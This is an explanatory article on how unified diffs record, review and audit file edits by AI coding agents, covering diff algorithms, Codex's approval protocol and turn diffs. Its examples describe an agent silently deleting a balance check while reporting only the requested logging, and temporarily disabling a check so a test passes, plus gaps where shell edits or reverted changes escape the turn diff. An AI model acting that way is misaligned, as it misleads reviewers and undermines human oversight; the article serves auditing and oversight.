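# Diffs as a record of file changes made by AI agents: how they are computed, reviewed, audited and undone

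## What a unified diff shows

A diff lists, line by line, the differences between two versions of a file. Programmers used diffs to share and check changes long before language models wrote code. The common format today is the unified diff, which Wayne Davison designed for GNU diff, a free program that compares files. According to GNU's *Unified Format*, no other program could produce it in the early 1990s. Language models now edit files on people's computers, and a diff is the usual record of what a model changed.

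### Agents, commits and pull requests

A language model produces only text, so it needs an ordinary program around it, called the harness, to change a file. Willison's *How coding agents work* defines a tool as a function that the harness makes available to the model. The model writes a call to the function in its output, and the harness finds the call, runs it and puts the result into the model's next input. A coding agent is a language model running in this loop with tools that let it read files, edit them and run commands. Willison's *What is agentic engineering?* lists Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI as popular examples.

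*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes one turn of the loop, meaning a user request and all the work the agent does in answer to it. A turn may contain hundreds of tool calls, and it always ends when the model stops calling tools and writes a message to the user, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for". Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, points out that the main output is often the code on the user's machine rather than this message. The loop as he describes it has no step that checks the message against the changed files.

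A version of a file is its full contents at one moment. Software projects commonly keep their versions in Git, a program that saves the state of a whole project each time somebody makes a commit. The commit also holds an author, a date, a message and a link to the commit before it. According to Git's glossary, Git "does not store changes, but states". When somebody wants to see what a commit changed, Git computes the diff from two saved states.

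A pull request is a proposal to merge a set of commits into a project. Many projects handle theirs on GitHub, a website where developers keep Git projects and work on them together. GitHub's *About pull requests* explains that the page for a pull request has one tab with the proposer's description and another, "Files changed", with the diff. A person or a model writes the description, but GitHub computes the diff from the saved states, comparing the latest proposed commit with the last commit that the proposal and the project had in common when the proposer opened the pull request.

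### A seven-line function

Suppose a project has a file, `account.py`, with a single Python function that takes money out of an account:

```
def withdraw(balance, amount):
    if amount <= 0:
        raise ValueError("amount must be positive")
    if amount > balance:
        raise ValueError("insufficient funds")
    balance = balance - amount
    return balance
```

Lines 2 and 3 refuse an amount that is zero or negative. Lines 4 and 5 refuse to take out more than the account holds. Line 6 subtracts and line 7 returns the new balance. A user asks a coding agent to log each withdrawal, and asks for nothing else. Afterwards the file looks like this (`log` is a function that already exists elsewhere in the project):

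```
def withdraw(balance, amount):
    if amount <= 0:
        raise ValueError("amount must be positive")
    balance = balance - amount
    log(amount)
    return balance
```

The agent added the logging. It also deleted the balance check, so a customer with 50 in the account can now withdraw 500.

A reviewer who opened only the new file would see six tidy lines. Every one of them is fine, and a missing line leaves no gap on the page. To notice the problem the reviewer would have to remember, or go and look up, that the old function did something more. This seems the best reason to show reviewers a diff instead of the whole new file. Length is another: the manual of GNU recommends diffs for sending out updates especially when the differences are small compared with the complete files. That advantage is absent here, since the diff of this tiny file is longer than the file itself:

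```
--- a/account.py
+++ b/account.py
@@ -1,7 +1,6 @@
 def withdraw(balance, amount):
     if amount <= 0:
         raise ValueError("amount must be positive")
-    if amount > balance:
-        raise ValueError("insufficient funds")
     balance = balance - amount
+    log(amount)
     return balance
```

In a file of two thousand lines the same edit would need only two more lines of diff.

### Reading it from the top

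The first line, which starts with `---`, names the old version of the file, and the second, which starts with `+++`, names the new one. GNU diff adds the time each file last changed. Git leaves out the time and puts `a/` and `b/` in front of the names. These prefixes mean "before" and "after" and don't refer to actual folders. If the agent had created the file, the first line would name `/dev/null`, which Unix treats as an empty file. If it had deleted the file, the second line would name `/dev/null`.

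Git also prints lines above these two, as Git's *Generating patch text with -p* describes. One repeats the file names. Another, the index line, contains one identifier for the file's contents before the change and one for the contents after it. Git calculates each identifier from the contents, so the index line shows exactly which two versions the diff compares.

The next line, `@@ -1,7 +1,6 @@`, is the header of a hunk, a block of the diff that covers one region of the file. Here `-1,7` means that the hunk starts at line 1 of the old file and covers 7 lines, and `+1,6` means that it starts at line 1 of the new file and covers 6. The body of the hunk has five unchanged lines, two removed lines and one added line, which gives seven lines for the old file (5 + 2) and six for the new one (5 + 1). Where it can, Git puts the name of the enclosing function after the second `@@`, which helps when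 a hunk begins deep inside a long function.

When a file has several hunks, the old and new start numbers can differ in the later ones. GNU's *An Example of Unified Format* compares two versions of the opening of the *Tao Te Ching*. Its first hunk has the same header as the withdraw diff, and its second has the header `@@ -9,3 +8,6 @@`. The first hunk shortens the text by one line, so old line 9 becomes line 8. The second hunk goes from three lines to six because the new version has three more lines at the end.

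Each line in the body of a unified diff starts with a marker: a space if the line is in both versions, a minus sign if it is only in the old one, or a plus sign if it is only in the new one. There is no marker for an altered line, so the diff shows the whole old line with a minus and the whole new line with a plus, even if only one letter changes, as when "The Named" becomes "The named" in GNU's example. GitHub's *About comparing branches in pull requests* describes a view with additions in green and removals in red, either in one column or with the old and new text side by side.

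The unchanged lines around a change are context lines. GNU diff prints three on each side unless the user asks for another number. The withdraw diff has three above the deletion and only one below the addition, because the file ends there. It would be possible to do without them. With the context set to zero, the same edit comes out as two hunks:

```
@@ -4,2 +3,0 @@
-    if amount > balance:
-        raise ValueError("insufficient funds")
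@@ -6,0 +5 @@
+    log(amount)
```

These headers follow two rules that are easy to get wrong. A post on Artima (2006) calls GNU's own specification "hopelessly incomplete" and gives the rules as worked out by experiment. When a side has one line, diff leaves out the count, which is why `+5` appears alone. When a side has no lines, the start number is that of the line just before the gap. Here, the removed lines used to follow what is now line 3, and the new line goes in after the old line 6.

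The short version is accurate but hard to judge, because it doesn't show that the deleted check belonged to a function that pays out money. According to GNU, context lines also let a program find the right place for a change in a copy of the file that has changed slightly.

### What the reviewer can see

Suppose the agent ends its turn with the message "I added logging to `withdraw`." The message is true but omits the deletion. The diff shows two lines with minus signs in the middle of an edit that should have deleted nothing. The program that computed the diff compared only the two files, without access to the request or the message, and marked those lines because they are in the first file but missing from the second.

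It is hard to say how often an agent's message and its diff disagree in this way. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026), a comparison of pull requests by agents and by people, measured how close the descriptions were to the diffs in wording and in meaning, and found consistently high agreement in meaning for the agents. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) starts from the concern that models sometimes write false statements and that reviewers rely on the description to learn what a change is for. The high agreement suggests that agents' descriptions are seldom unrelated to the code, but it is weaker evidence that they leave nothing out. For example, "I added logging to `withdraw`" is close in meaning to a diff that contains `log(amount)`, so the automatic check for unusually low similarity that *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* proposes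 would quite possibly miss a change that the message omits.

However, the notation doesn't distinguish requested lines from unrequested ones, so the reviewer also needs to see the request. The reviewer also can't tell from these eleven lines whether the deletion does any harm. Every caller of `withdraw` may already check the balance, in which case the agent removed a duplicate check. Because the diff shows the deletion, the reviewer knows to ask whoever ran the agent about it.

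### Diffs that a model writes

Everything so far concerns diffs that a program computes from two existing files. Language models also write diffs to edit files, and the two kinds can look the same.

GNU's manual describes `diff` as subtracting one file from another to get the difference, and `patch` as adding the difference to the first file to reproduce the second. A diff used to change a file is called a patch. When a model writes a patch, the new version of the file does not exist yet, so the model has to predict what the difference should be. A program must then apply the patch to the file.

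OpenAI's *Apply Patch* documents such an arrangement for developers who build on its models. The model returns one or more operations, each of which creates, updates or deletes one file. An update operation contains a path and a diff in OpenAI's own notation, which has no line numbers. The developer's program tries to apply the diff and sends back either "completed" or "failed" with an explanation, such as "file not found on disk", so that the model can try again.

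A patch can fail because of a difference in spacing. In the guide's own example, the file contains the line `return fib(n - 1) + fib(n - 2)`, but the sample diff removes `return fib(n-1) + fib(n-2)`, without spaces around the minus signs. A program that looks for the exact line will not find it. This is probably a mistake in the documentation and not something a model did, but a model that reproduces a line from memory can easily make the same mistake. A computed diff cannot contain this mistake because the program copies the removed lines from the old file.

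The difference is even clearer when a whole file is deleted. In OpenAI's scheme, the instruction to delete a file contains only a path, with no diff. A computed text diff of the same deletion normally includes every line of the lost file, each preceded by a minus sign. Someone who kept only the instruction would know which file was deleted but not what it contained.

Some programs apply patches less strictly and may apply one in the wrong place. GNU `patch` first tries the line number in the hunk header, shifted by the offset the previous hunk needed. If the lines there do not match, it searches forward and backward for a place where all the context lines match. If that fails, it searches again while ignoring the first and last lines of context. If that also fails, it ignores two lines at each end by default. The number of ignored lines is called the fuzz factor, and according to the GNU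 manual, a larger one makes a faulty patch more likely. In the withdraw diff, only the first context line names the function, so a search that ignores it could match a similar function elsewhere in the file. If `patch` finds no match, it writes the hunk to a separate reject file.

GNU guarantees the result only when `patch` works on an exact copy of the file from which the diff came. An agent's patch does not always meet that condition, because the user or another program may have edited the file after the model last read it. So the patch a reviewer reads is a proposal, and even the status "completed" means only that the program applied it. GNU advises computing a fresh diff between the original file and the patched one, to see whether the changes make sense, when `patch` may have guessed wrongly without detecting the error. This requires a copy of the original, which OpenAI's guide suggests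 making before applying any patch.

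## How diff and Git compute the changes between two files

A diff program first splits both files into lines. It then chooses a set of lines to treat as unchanged, and marks the remaining lines in the old file as removed and those in the new file as added. The choice of unchanged lines mostly determines whether people find the diff clear or confusing.

### The longest common subsequence

A subsequence of a file is what remains after deleting any number of its lines and keeping the rest in order. A common subsequence is a subsequence of both files, and the program can treat its lines as unchanged. Two lines normally match only if every character is the same.

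Every common subsequence gives a correct diff, even an empty one. For the `withdraw` function, the empty one gives a diff that deletes all seven old lines and adds all six new ones. `patch` could rebuild the new file from this diff, but a reviewer would learn very little from it. Diff programs therefore search for a longest common subsequence, measured in lines.

Suppose the old file has N lines, the new file has M lines and the common subsequence has L lines. Then the diff removes N - L lines and adds M - L lines, so the number of edits D is

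D = (N - L) + (M - L) = N + M - 2L.

In the `withdraw` example, N is 7, M is 6 and the diff has five unchanged lines, so L is 5. Then D = 7 + 6 - 10 = 3, matching the two removals and one addition in the diff. L cannot be 6, because one of the six new lines, `log(amount)`, is missing from the old file. N and M are fixed, so the largest possible L always gives the smallest possible D.

A simple way to find L is to fill in a table. The cell for (x, y) holds the length of the longest common subsequence of the first x old lines and the first y new lines. If old line x matches new line y, the cell gets one more than the cell for (x - 1, y - 1). Otherwise it gets the larger of the values for (x - 1, y) and (x, y - 1). The last cell holds L. For two files of 2,000 lines each, the table has four million cells, even if only three lines changed.

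### Myers' algorithm

In *An O(ND) Difference Algorithm and Its Variations*, Myers (1986) showed how to skip most of that table when the files are similar, as they usually are when a programmer wants to know what changed. GNU diff and Git both use versions of his algorithm.

Myers treats the problem as finding a path across a grid, which he calls the edit graph. The old lines run across the top and the new lines run down the side. At point (x, y), the path has covered the first x old lines and the first y new lines. A step to the right removes the next old line, and a step down adds the next new line. Each counts as one edit. A diagonal step keeps a line and adds no edits, but it is possible only where the next old line and the next new line match. If the files have N old lines and M new lines, the shortest diff is the path from (0, 0) to (N, M) with the fewest edits.

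The algorithm finds the points it can reach with no edits, then with one, then two, and so on. To keep the search manageable, it numbers the grid's diagonals by k = x - y. Removing a line raises k by one, adding a line lowers it by one, and keeping a line leaves it the same, so after D edits a path can only be on one of the D + 1 diagonals -D, -D + 2, ..., D.

The algorithm stores only the furthest point reached on each diagonal, because a path that has got less far on the same diagonal with the same number of edits can't finish with fewer edits. To find the furthest point on diagonal k with D edits, it starts from the points stored for D - 1 edits. It steps right from diagonal k - 1 or down from diagonal k + 1, whichever gets further, and then moves diagonally for as long as the lines match. Myers calls such a run of matches a snake.

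Here are the furthest points for the `withdraw` example, in a layout similar to the one in *The Myers diff algorithm* (2017), a tutorial:

| k | D = 0 | D = 1 | D = 2 | D = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | | | (6, 4) | |
| 1 | | (4, 3) | | (7, 6) |
| 0 | (3, 3) | | (4, 4) | |
| -1 | | (3, 4) | | (4, 5) |
| -2 | | | (3, 5) | |
| -3 | | | | (3, 6) |

With no edits, the path can keep the first three lines and reach (3, 3). It stops there because old line 4 is the balance check and new line 4 is the subtraction. With one edit, the path can reach (4, 3) by removing old line 4, or (3, 4) by adding new line 4. At both points, the next old line differs from the next new line.

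With two edits, the algorithm can also remove old line 5, moving from (4, 3) to (5, 3). The subtraction is now the next line in both files, so the path moves diagonally to (6, 4). The points on the other two diagonals, (4, 4) and (3, 5), are further behind.

The end of the grid, (7, 6), is on diagonal 1. The third edit can reach that diagonal by a removal from (4, 4) to (5, 4) or an addition from (6, 4) to (6, 5). The addition gets further. After it, `return balance` matches, so the path moves diagonally to (7, 6). The search stops with D = 3, having recorded nine furthest points on a grid of 56 points.

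The search so far gives the length of the shortest diff but not its contents. To recover them, the algorithm saves a copy of the furthest points after each round and traces the path back from the end. The path reached (7, 6) by adding `log(amount)` at (6, 4) and then keeping the `return`. It reached (6, 4) by removing old line 5 at (4, 3) and then keeping the subtraction, and it reached (4, 3) by removing old line 4 at (3, 3). In forward order, the diff keeps three lines, removes two, keeps one, adds one and keeps one.

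O(ND) means that the running time grows at most in proportion to the combined length of the files (N) times the number of edits (D). Myers shows that the search stays within a band of at most 2D + 1 diagonals. For two files of about 2,000 lines that differ by three edits, the band has at most about 14,000 points, compared with four million cells in the full table. This speed helps when a harness computes diffs while the agent is still working, as OpenAI's Codex does during a turn.

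The advantage shrinks as the files diverge. When the files have nothing in common, D is N + M, and Myers notes that an older algorithm by Hunt and Szymanski is faster in that case. Saving a copy after every round also takes memory in proportion to D squared. He therefore gives a variant that searches from both ends of the grid until the two searches overlap, then repeats this on the two halves. He used it to compare two sequences of 1.5 million bytes, which differed by more than 500 edits, in under two minutes on a VAX computer of the time.

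By default, Git may produce a diff that is slightly longer than necessary. Its `--minimal` option takes extra time to find the smallest possible diff, which implies that the default doesn't guarantee one.

### From edits to hunks

The search produces a list of changes, each of which is a run of removed lines, a run of added lines or both at the same place. Git's code for turning this list into hunks comes from the library *LibXDiff* (Libenzi, 2003). The code counts the unchanged lines between each pair of neighbouring changes and puts both changes in one hunk if the count is no more than the inter-hunk context setting plus twice the number of context lines.

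With the usual three context lines and Git's default inter-hunk context of zero, two changes share a hunk if at most six unchanged lines separate them. With six, the three context lines after the first change meet the three before the second. With seven, Git starts a new hunk and leaves out the middle line.

In `withdraw`, only the subtraction lies between the removed check and the added `log(amount)`, so the two changes share a hunk. Setting the context to zero also sets the limit to zero, which is why the same edit then produced two hunks.

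Next the program extends the hunk by up to three lines at each end, stopping at the beginning or end of the file. It then counts the lines the hunk covers in each version and puts the counts in the header. For `withdraw`, the header is `@@ -1,7 +1,6 @@`. If the function instead began at line 801 of a longer file, the hunk would have two more lines of context at the bottom and the header would be `@@ -801,9 +801,8 @@`.

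Within each change, the code always prints removed lines before added ones. This order is a convention and is unrelated to the order in which anyone typed or deleted the lines.

Git's `-W` option prints the whole function around each change, for reviewers who want to see more. This is perhaps a better default than three lines of context for agents' edits, because a reviewer may need to see code twenty lines further down to notice that an unrequested deletion is harmful.

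### Several diffs can be equally short

There may be more than one longest common subsequence, or more than one way to line it up. Suppose the old file has the lines `x` and `}`, and the new file has `x`, `}`, `y` and `}`. Both old lines survive, so D = 2 + 4 - 4 = 2. But the old brace could be either of the new ones. If it is the upper one, the diff is:

```
 x
 }
+y
+}
```

If it is the lower one, the diff is:

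```
 x
+}
+y
 }
```

Both diffs are correct, and each has two edits. If `y` and its brace stand for a new function, most programmers would say that the author added `y` and then `}`, and would find the other diff odd. The two files contain no evidence of which the author did. *Myers diff in linear space* (2017) points out that the choice among equally short diffs has to match people's intuition about how their code changed.

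When an inserted block can slide up or down by a line without changing the result, Git's indent heuristic, which is on by default, shifts the block's edges to make the patch easier to read.

A harder problem is that the search can match the wrong lines. Code is full of blank lines and lines with a single brace, and each counts as much towards L as a line containing a whole statement. Myers' algorithm may therefore match several stray braces and break up a statement that nobody changed.

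Bram Cohen's patience diff starts from lines that occur exactly once in each file. It finds the longest common subsequence of those lines, treats the lines in that subsequence as fixed points, and repeats the process in the stretches between them. A brace that occurs forty times in the file can become a fixed point if it occurs only once in such a stretch.

Histogram diff extends this to files without unique lines. It counts how often each line occurs in the old file, then searches the new file for a matching line with the lowest count. That match splits both files in two, and the algorithm repeats the process above and below it. All three methods give the same diff for `withdraw` because no line in it repeats. Favoring rare lines doesn't help with `x` and `}` either. Both methods that favor rare lines keep `x`, which leaves one old brace that could match either of two new ones.

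*How Different Are Different diff Algorithms in Git?* (Nugroho, Hata and Matsumoto, 2019) illustrates the difference with a Java example. A developer added a check at the start of a function and rearranged the conditions after it, but left one assignment unchanged. Myers' algorithm matched braces around the assignment and showed the assignment as both removed and added. The histogram algorithm split the files at the line with the function's name, then split the rest at the assignment, so it kept the assignment as a context line.

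A shorter diff can describe an edit less accurately. In another example, a developer moved a check from one function into a new helper function. Myers' algorithm produced 11 changed lines, keeping the moved check as unchanged and marking two untouched statements as removed and added again. The histogram algorithm produced 13 changed lines but was closer to what the developer did, because it kept the statements in place and marked the check as moved out.

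Nugroho and colleagues also measured how often the choice of algorithm matters by running both over the histories of 14 open-source Java projects, ignoring changes in spacing and blank lines. Depending on the project, the counts of added and removed lines differed in 1.7% to 8.2% of commits, and the positions of the changed lines differed in 2.8% to 13.9%. Across all the projects, the positions differed in 20,535 of about 468,000 changed files, a little over 4%, so a reviewer would get the same diff from either algorithm for most edits.

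To find out which diffs were better, two of the authors independently judged a random sample of 377 files in which the algorithms disagreed:

| Kind of change | Files | Histogram better | Myers better | Equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 243 | 152 (62.6%) | 41 (16.9%) | 50 (20.6%) |
| Comments and other text | 134 | 18 (13.4%) | 20 (14.9%) | 96 (71.6%) |

A diff counted as "better" if it kept the unchanged lines and grouped the changed ones to fit the developer's edit. These judgements were subjective, and they were made by researchers with a hypothesis rather than by reviewers at work. The researchers agreed fairly well (a kappa of about 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement). I expect the preference for histogram to hold for other languages with many braces, but the sample was mostly Java, so the study can't confirm this.

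Researchers often trace a bug by taking the lines that its fix removed and looking up which earlier commit added them. The same study found that, in ten Apache projects, the two algorithms identified different lines for 6.0% to 13.3% of the bug-fixing commits. Someone who uses diffs to find which commit, and so which person or agent, introduced a bug may therefore get a different answer after changing one Git setting.

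Histogram diff can also produce poor results, as in a small example from *Documentation/diff-options*, a text Beller (2018) proposed for Git's manual. The old file has the numbers 1 to 100, one per line, and the new file has 99 followed by the odd numbers from 1 to 97. Every number occurs once, so the algorithm can't use rarity to choose where to split the files. If it happens to split at 99, no other numbers can match, and the diff needs 148 edits. Keeping the 49 odd numbers below 99 would need only 52. *xdiff*, a patch for Git's diff code, describes a real case in which a histogram diff of a translation file shows the same line as both removed and added.

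Accounts of histogram diff's speed differ. Beller says it is often the fastest of Git's four methods, but Newren found it about 2% slower than Myers' algorithm in a cursory test, reported in *merge-ort*, a change that made Git use histogram diff for merging. Newren thought its slower speed had kept it from becoming the default. According to Git's *diff-algorithm-option*, Myers' algorithm was still the default for showing diffs as of version 2.53.0. Users can choose another algorithm or name a line that Git should try to keep as a fixed point.

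### Moves, renames, binary files and reformatting

A common subsequence keeps lines in order. If a block moves from the top of a file to the bottom, the subsequence can't include both the block and the lines it passes, so the diff must show one of them as removed and added again. Myers notes that commands such as "move" are closer to how people edit, but that allowing them leads to a different mathematical problem.

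After computing a diff, Git can look for moved code. With the `--color-moved` option, which is off by default, Git compares the removed lines with the added lines and gives matching blocks their own colour. The usual modes ignore blocks with fewer than 20 letters and digits. If an agent moved the two-line balance check from `withdraw` into a helper function, Git could colour both lines as moved, but a moved `log(amount)` would be too short.

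Renames raise the same difficulty for whole files. Git's commits record states, not renames, so Git has to guess which files were renamed. It lists the files that exist only in the old state and those that exist only in the new one, and first pairs any that are identical. According to Git's documentation, it next compares files that have the same name in different folders, then compares every remaining old file with every remaining new file and pairs the most similar. By default, two files count as a rename if they are at least 50% similar. Comparing every remaining pair takes time proportional to the number of old files times the number of new ones, so Git limits how many files it compares this way.

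The guess can be wrong. In the documentation's example, somebody deletes `docs/ext.txt` and creates both `docs/config/ext.txt` and `docs/ext.md`. Git may report that `docs/ext.txt` moved to `docs/config/ext.txt` because the name is the same, even if `docs/ext.md` is more similar to the deleted file. If an agent renames a file and also rewrites most of it, the similarity can fall below the threshold. The diff then shows one file deleted and another created, and doesn't help the reviewer compare them. The diff doesn't show which command the agent ran in either case.

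Binary files, such as images, have no lines to compare, so Git prints dashes for them when it lists the number of added and removed lines in each file. The option `--binary` adds an encoded version of the change that a program can apply but a person can't read. A filter can instead turn the file into text before the comparison. According to Git's documentation, people can read the resulting diff, but no program can apply it. The option `--irreversible-delete` leaves out the contents of deleted files so that reviewers don't have to read them, but nobody can restore a deleted file from such a diff.

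Reformatting causes the most noise. If a tool changes the indentation of a whole file, every line becomes a different line, and a real change somewhere among them is hard to find. The option `-w` tells Git to ignore spaces when it compares lines. This is convenient, but in Python it is also risky, because indentation is part of the program. Suppose an agent indents the subtraction in the original `withdraw` by four more spaces:

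```
    if amount > balance:
        raise ValueError("insufficient funds")
        balance = balance - amount
    return balance
```

The subtraction is now inside the `if` block, after a `raise`, so it never runs. A customer can withdraw money and keep the same balance. An ordinary diff shows the line as removed and added, but with `-w` the diff is empty.

Ignoring spaces doesn't help when a tool breaks a long line in two, since the comparison is still line by line. Git's word diff is more useful there because it marks the changed words within each hunk of the ordinary diff.

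### Comparing syntax trees

Many of these problems arise because a line is an arbitrary unit of code. A compiler works with a syntax tree, in which a function contains statements, an `if` statement contains a condition and a body, and so on down to single names and numbers. A syntax-tree diff parses both versions of a file into trees and compares them.

GumTree, which Falleri and colleagues published in 2014, is a well-known example. It first matches identical subtrees, starting with the largest, and then matches the larger structures around them if they have enough matched parts in common. It then derives a list of tree edits from these matches. A moved block can be a single edit, whereas a line diff shows it as a removal and an addition. Change Distiller, an older tool in the survey by Nugroho and colleagues, can also classify changes, for example by whether they affect the declaration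 or the body of a function.

Difftastic, a command-line tool for reading diffs, also compares parsed code. Like Myers's algorithm, it searches for a shortest path through a graph, but its graph is much larger, and each point is a pair of positions, one in each file's syntax tree.

Tree diffs seem most clearly better at handling reformatting. In a language such as Java, changing the indentation doesn't change the tree, so there is nothing to report. In the Python example above, the tree does change, because the subtraction moves into the body of the `if`. A tree diff could therefore omit the harmless spacing change and still report the harmful one, which `-w` cannot do.

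A tree diff tool needs a parser for every language in the project, and one of the tools in the survey handled only Python, Java, C and C++. If an agent leaves a file with a syntax error, there may be no complete tree to compare, although reviewers probably need the diff most then. Matching trees also takes more time and memory than matching lines, and difftastic can be slow on files with many changes. Nugroho and colleagues say text diffs remain widely used, despite the advantages of trees, because they are simple and fast.

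Tree diffs are also less useful as records, because `patch` and Git apply changes to lines of text and don't accept a list of tree edits or difftastic's output. A team that reviews an agent's work with a tree diff still needs the line diff or the saved files to apply the change elsewhere or undo it.

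## How OpenAI's Codex records edits and asks for approval

OpenAI's Codex produces two kinds of diff. One describes a single edit, which Codex can show to the user for approval before changing the file. The other describes the combined result of a turn so far. They often look alike, but each leaves out things that the other includes.

The Codex harness reports its work to a client, the program in which the user sees that work, such as the Codex extension for the editor VS Code. *Unlocking the Codex harness* (Chen, 2026) explains that the harness reports its work as a series of items. An item can be a user's message, a command or a change to files. The harness sends `item/started` when an item begins and `item/completed` when it ends. OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, the documentation for people who write clients, tells them to treat the version of the item in `item/completed` as authoritative.

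### One edit as an item

Suppose the agent sets out to add logging to `withdraw` and drops the balance check, as before. The model calls the tool `apply_patch` with a patch in OpenAI's own notation, which is called V4A. Codex turns the patch into a `fileChange` item, which looks roughly like this (with the diff cut short):

```
{
  "type": "fileChange",
  "id": "call_17",
  "status": "inProgress",
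  "changes": [
    {
      "path": "/home/ana/bank/account.py",
      "kind": "update",
      "diff": "@@ -1,7 +1,6 @@\n def withdraw(balance, ..."
    }
  ]
}
```

The `changes` list has one entry for each file in the patch. *[app-server] feat*, the commit that added this approval sequence to Codex, contains the code that fills in the entries. For an updated file, the `diff` field holds a unified diff. V4A has no line numbers, so Codex has to find where the patch applies in the file before it can write the hunk header, which shows the user where the edit would go.

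For a new file, the field holds the file's contents without plus signs. In the commit's example, this is the single line "Hello from Codex!". For a deleted file, the field holds the contents that the deletion would remove, without minus signs, so a client has to read `kind` to tell the two apart. If the agent renames a file, the code adds a line with the new path after the diff.

Anyone who has saved the item can recreate a deleted text file from it, which isn't possible with the model's own instruction.

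### The approval request and the four answers

Depending on the user's settings, Codex may need permission before it applies the patch. OpenAI gives the order of messages:

1. Codex sends `item/started` with the proposed changes and the status `inProgress`.
2. Codex sends `item/fileChange/requestApproval`.
3. The client answers `accept`, `acceptForSession`, `decline` or `cancel`.
4. Codex sends `serverRequest/resolved`, which confirms that the request is no longer open.
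5. Codex sends `item/completed` with the status `completed`, `failed` or `declined`.

The turn pauses until the client answers the approval request. The request contains the identifiers of the item, the turn and the conversation, and sometimes a reason or a folder in which the agent is requesting wider permission. It doesn't contain the diff, so the client has to look up the item by its identifier and show its changes.

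According to *[app-server] feat*, the inner part of Codex asks for approval before it reports that a patch has begun. If the server passed these messages on in that order, the approval request would refer to an item that the client had not yet received. The developers therefore made the server send `item/started` before the request. As a result, `inProgress` on a new item doesn't mean that Codex has started writing to the file.

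The protocol can't ensure that a client shows anyone the diff. The same commit includes a small client program that prints the identifiers and answers `accept` to every request. That is reasonable for testing, but its `accept` is identical to one from a developer who has read the diff.

The commit's code passes `decline` to the inner part of Codex as "denied" and `cancel` as "abort". A cancel presumably also stops the turn, while a decline lets the agent try something else. Both leave the item with the status `declined`, so the finished item doesn't show which answer the user gave. Each answer applies to the whole item, so if a patch changes three files, the user can't accept two and refuse the third.

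Codex treats an answer it can't read as a decline. If the approval request fails, for example because the client has disconnected, Codex refuses the patch and marks the item `failed`. Both choices are safe because a connection fault never lets an edit through. But `failed` can then mean either that Codex tried to apply the patch and couldn't, or that nobody answered the approval request.

When the settings don't require approval, Codex skips the request and sends only the started and completed items. A finished `fileChange` item has an identifier, the changes and a status, but no field for the user's answer. Edits that a user accepted and edits that Codex applied without asking both end as `completed`, so an auditor also needs the requests and answers to tell which edits a person approved.

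### The turn diff and its baseline

A long turn may contain dozens of patches, several of them to the same file, and most users would rather see the combined result. Codex therefore sends a second message, `turn/diff/updated`, with a single unified diff for the turn so far. Gabriel Peal added this feature in August 2025, and the commit message lists what the design detects and what it misses (Peal, 2025, in *core-agent-ide/codex-rs/exec*).

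In that design, Codex saves a file's contents as a baseline just before the model first patches it in a turn. It later compares the baseline with whatever is on disk at that moment. If the file doesn't exist yet, the baseline is `/dev/null`, so the whole file appears as added. *Turn Diff Tracking*, a third-party guide that quotes the code, adds that each file has an internal identifier that it keeps when the agent renames it. Codex doesn't have to infer renames as Git does, because the patch contains both paths.

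Peal names two advantages. If the agent patches a file and then runs a formatter (a program that tidies code layout) on it, the turn diff includes the formatter's changes. The turn diff also leaves out edits that the user or another agent makes to files this agent never patched.

If the user edits a file that the agent has also patched, the turn diff includes the user's edit as if the agent had made it. The turn diff also misses any file that changed only by means other than a patch, such as the output of a code generator that the agent ran.

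Peal describes this as the right tradeoff between reliability and completeness, and the alternatives also have problems. Codex could save the whole project at the start of the turn and compare everything at the end, which would catch the generated files but also include every edit that the user or another agent made in the meantime. Combining the patches without reading the disk would exclude the user's edits, but also the formatter's changes. Codex can't determine from a file's contents alone whether the user or a formatter that the agent ran changed a line.

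The turn diff can also omit changes made before Codex saves the baseline. Suppose the agent deletes the balance check from `withdraw` with a shell command and then adds `log(amount)` with `apply_patch`. Codex saves the baseline just before the patch, when the check is already gone, so the turn diff contains one added line and no removed ones. A reviewer who relied on it would miss the deletion. Comparing the file with the last Git commit would show the deletion, provided that the commit contained the check.

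### An edit that the agent takes back

Suppose a user asks why a test of large withdrawals fails. To find out whether the balance check is the cause, the agent switches it off:

```
@@ -1,7 +1,7 @@
 def withdraw(balance, amount):
     if amount <= 0:
         raise ValueError("amount must be positive")
-    if amount > balance:
+    if False:
         raise ValueError("insufficient funds")
     balance = balance - amount
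     return balance
```

The agent runs the test, which now passes, and then applies a patch that restores the line. The second diff is the same as the first with the two changed lines swapped:

```
@@ -1,7 +1,7 @@
 def withdraw(balance, amount):
     if amount <= 0:
         raise ValueError("amount must be positive")
-    if False:
+    if amount > balance:
         raise ValueError("insufficient funds")
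     balance = balance - amount
     return balance
```

The file on disk now matches the baseline, so the turn diff is empty. But Codex has sent two `fileChange` items, both `completed`, with an item for the test command between them.

The turn diff shows the net effect of the patches, and the items record their history. The net effect is usually enough for somebody deciding whether to merge the agent's work. Abandoned attempts contain nothing to merge, and a reviewer who had to read all of them in a long turn would have less attention for the code that remained.

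The edit history matters when something happened while the file was different. For a short time `withdraw` had no working balance check, and the agent ran a program that used it. This did no harm if the test used made-up accounts. But if somebody had connected it to a real payment system by mistake, money may have left an account, and an investigator who saw only the empty turn diff would have no reason to look. The turn diff also wouldn't show a password that an agent wrote into a file, uploaded and then removed.

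The result also depends on where the turn ends. If the agent had switched the check off in one turn and restored it in the next, each turn's diff would show one line removed and one added.

### Can the items replace the turn diff?

Codex doesn't save the turn diff as an item. Owen Lin, who added the `turn/diff/updated` message in November 2025, explains in a commit message that the diff "can always be recomputed" from the `fileChange` items (Lin, 2025, *Agent IDE*).

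This is true in the simplest case. A program can copy the original file, apply the completed patches in order, skipping patches that failed or that the user declined, and compare the result with the original. For the balance check that the agent switched off and on again, this correctly gives an empty diff.

A `fileChange` item no longer matches the file on disk if a formatter later changes the lines the agent edited. For example, if the agent adds the line `log( amount )` and then runs a formatter that removes the spaces inside the brackets, the item still contains the spaces but the file doesn't. A diff recomputed from the items would therefore include a line that is no longer in the file. The turn diff shows the current line because Codex computes it from the disk.

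A two-space change hardly matters, but the formatter may also have changed two hundred other lines in the same file. Those changes all appear in the turn diff but not in any `fileChange` item. Codex also records the command that ran the formatter, with its output and exit code, but formatters seldom print every line they change.

Working backwards from the finished file doesn't solve the problem. A program that tries to undo the agent's patch won't find `log( amount )`, which at least reveals that something else changed the file. If the formatter changed only lines outside the patch's hunk, the undo will succeed but produce an "original" that already contains the formatter's changes, so the recomputed diff will omit them without warning.

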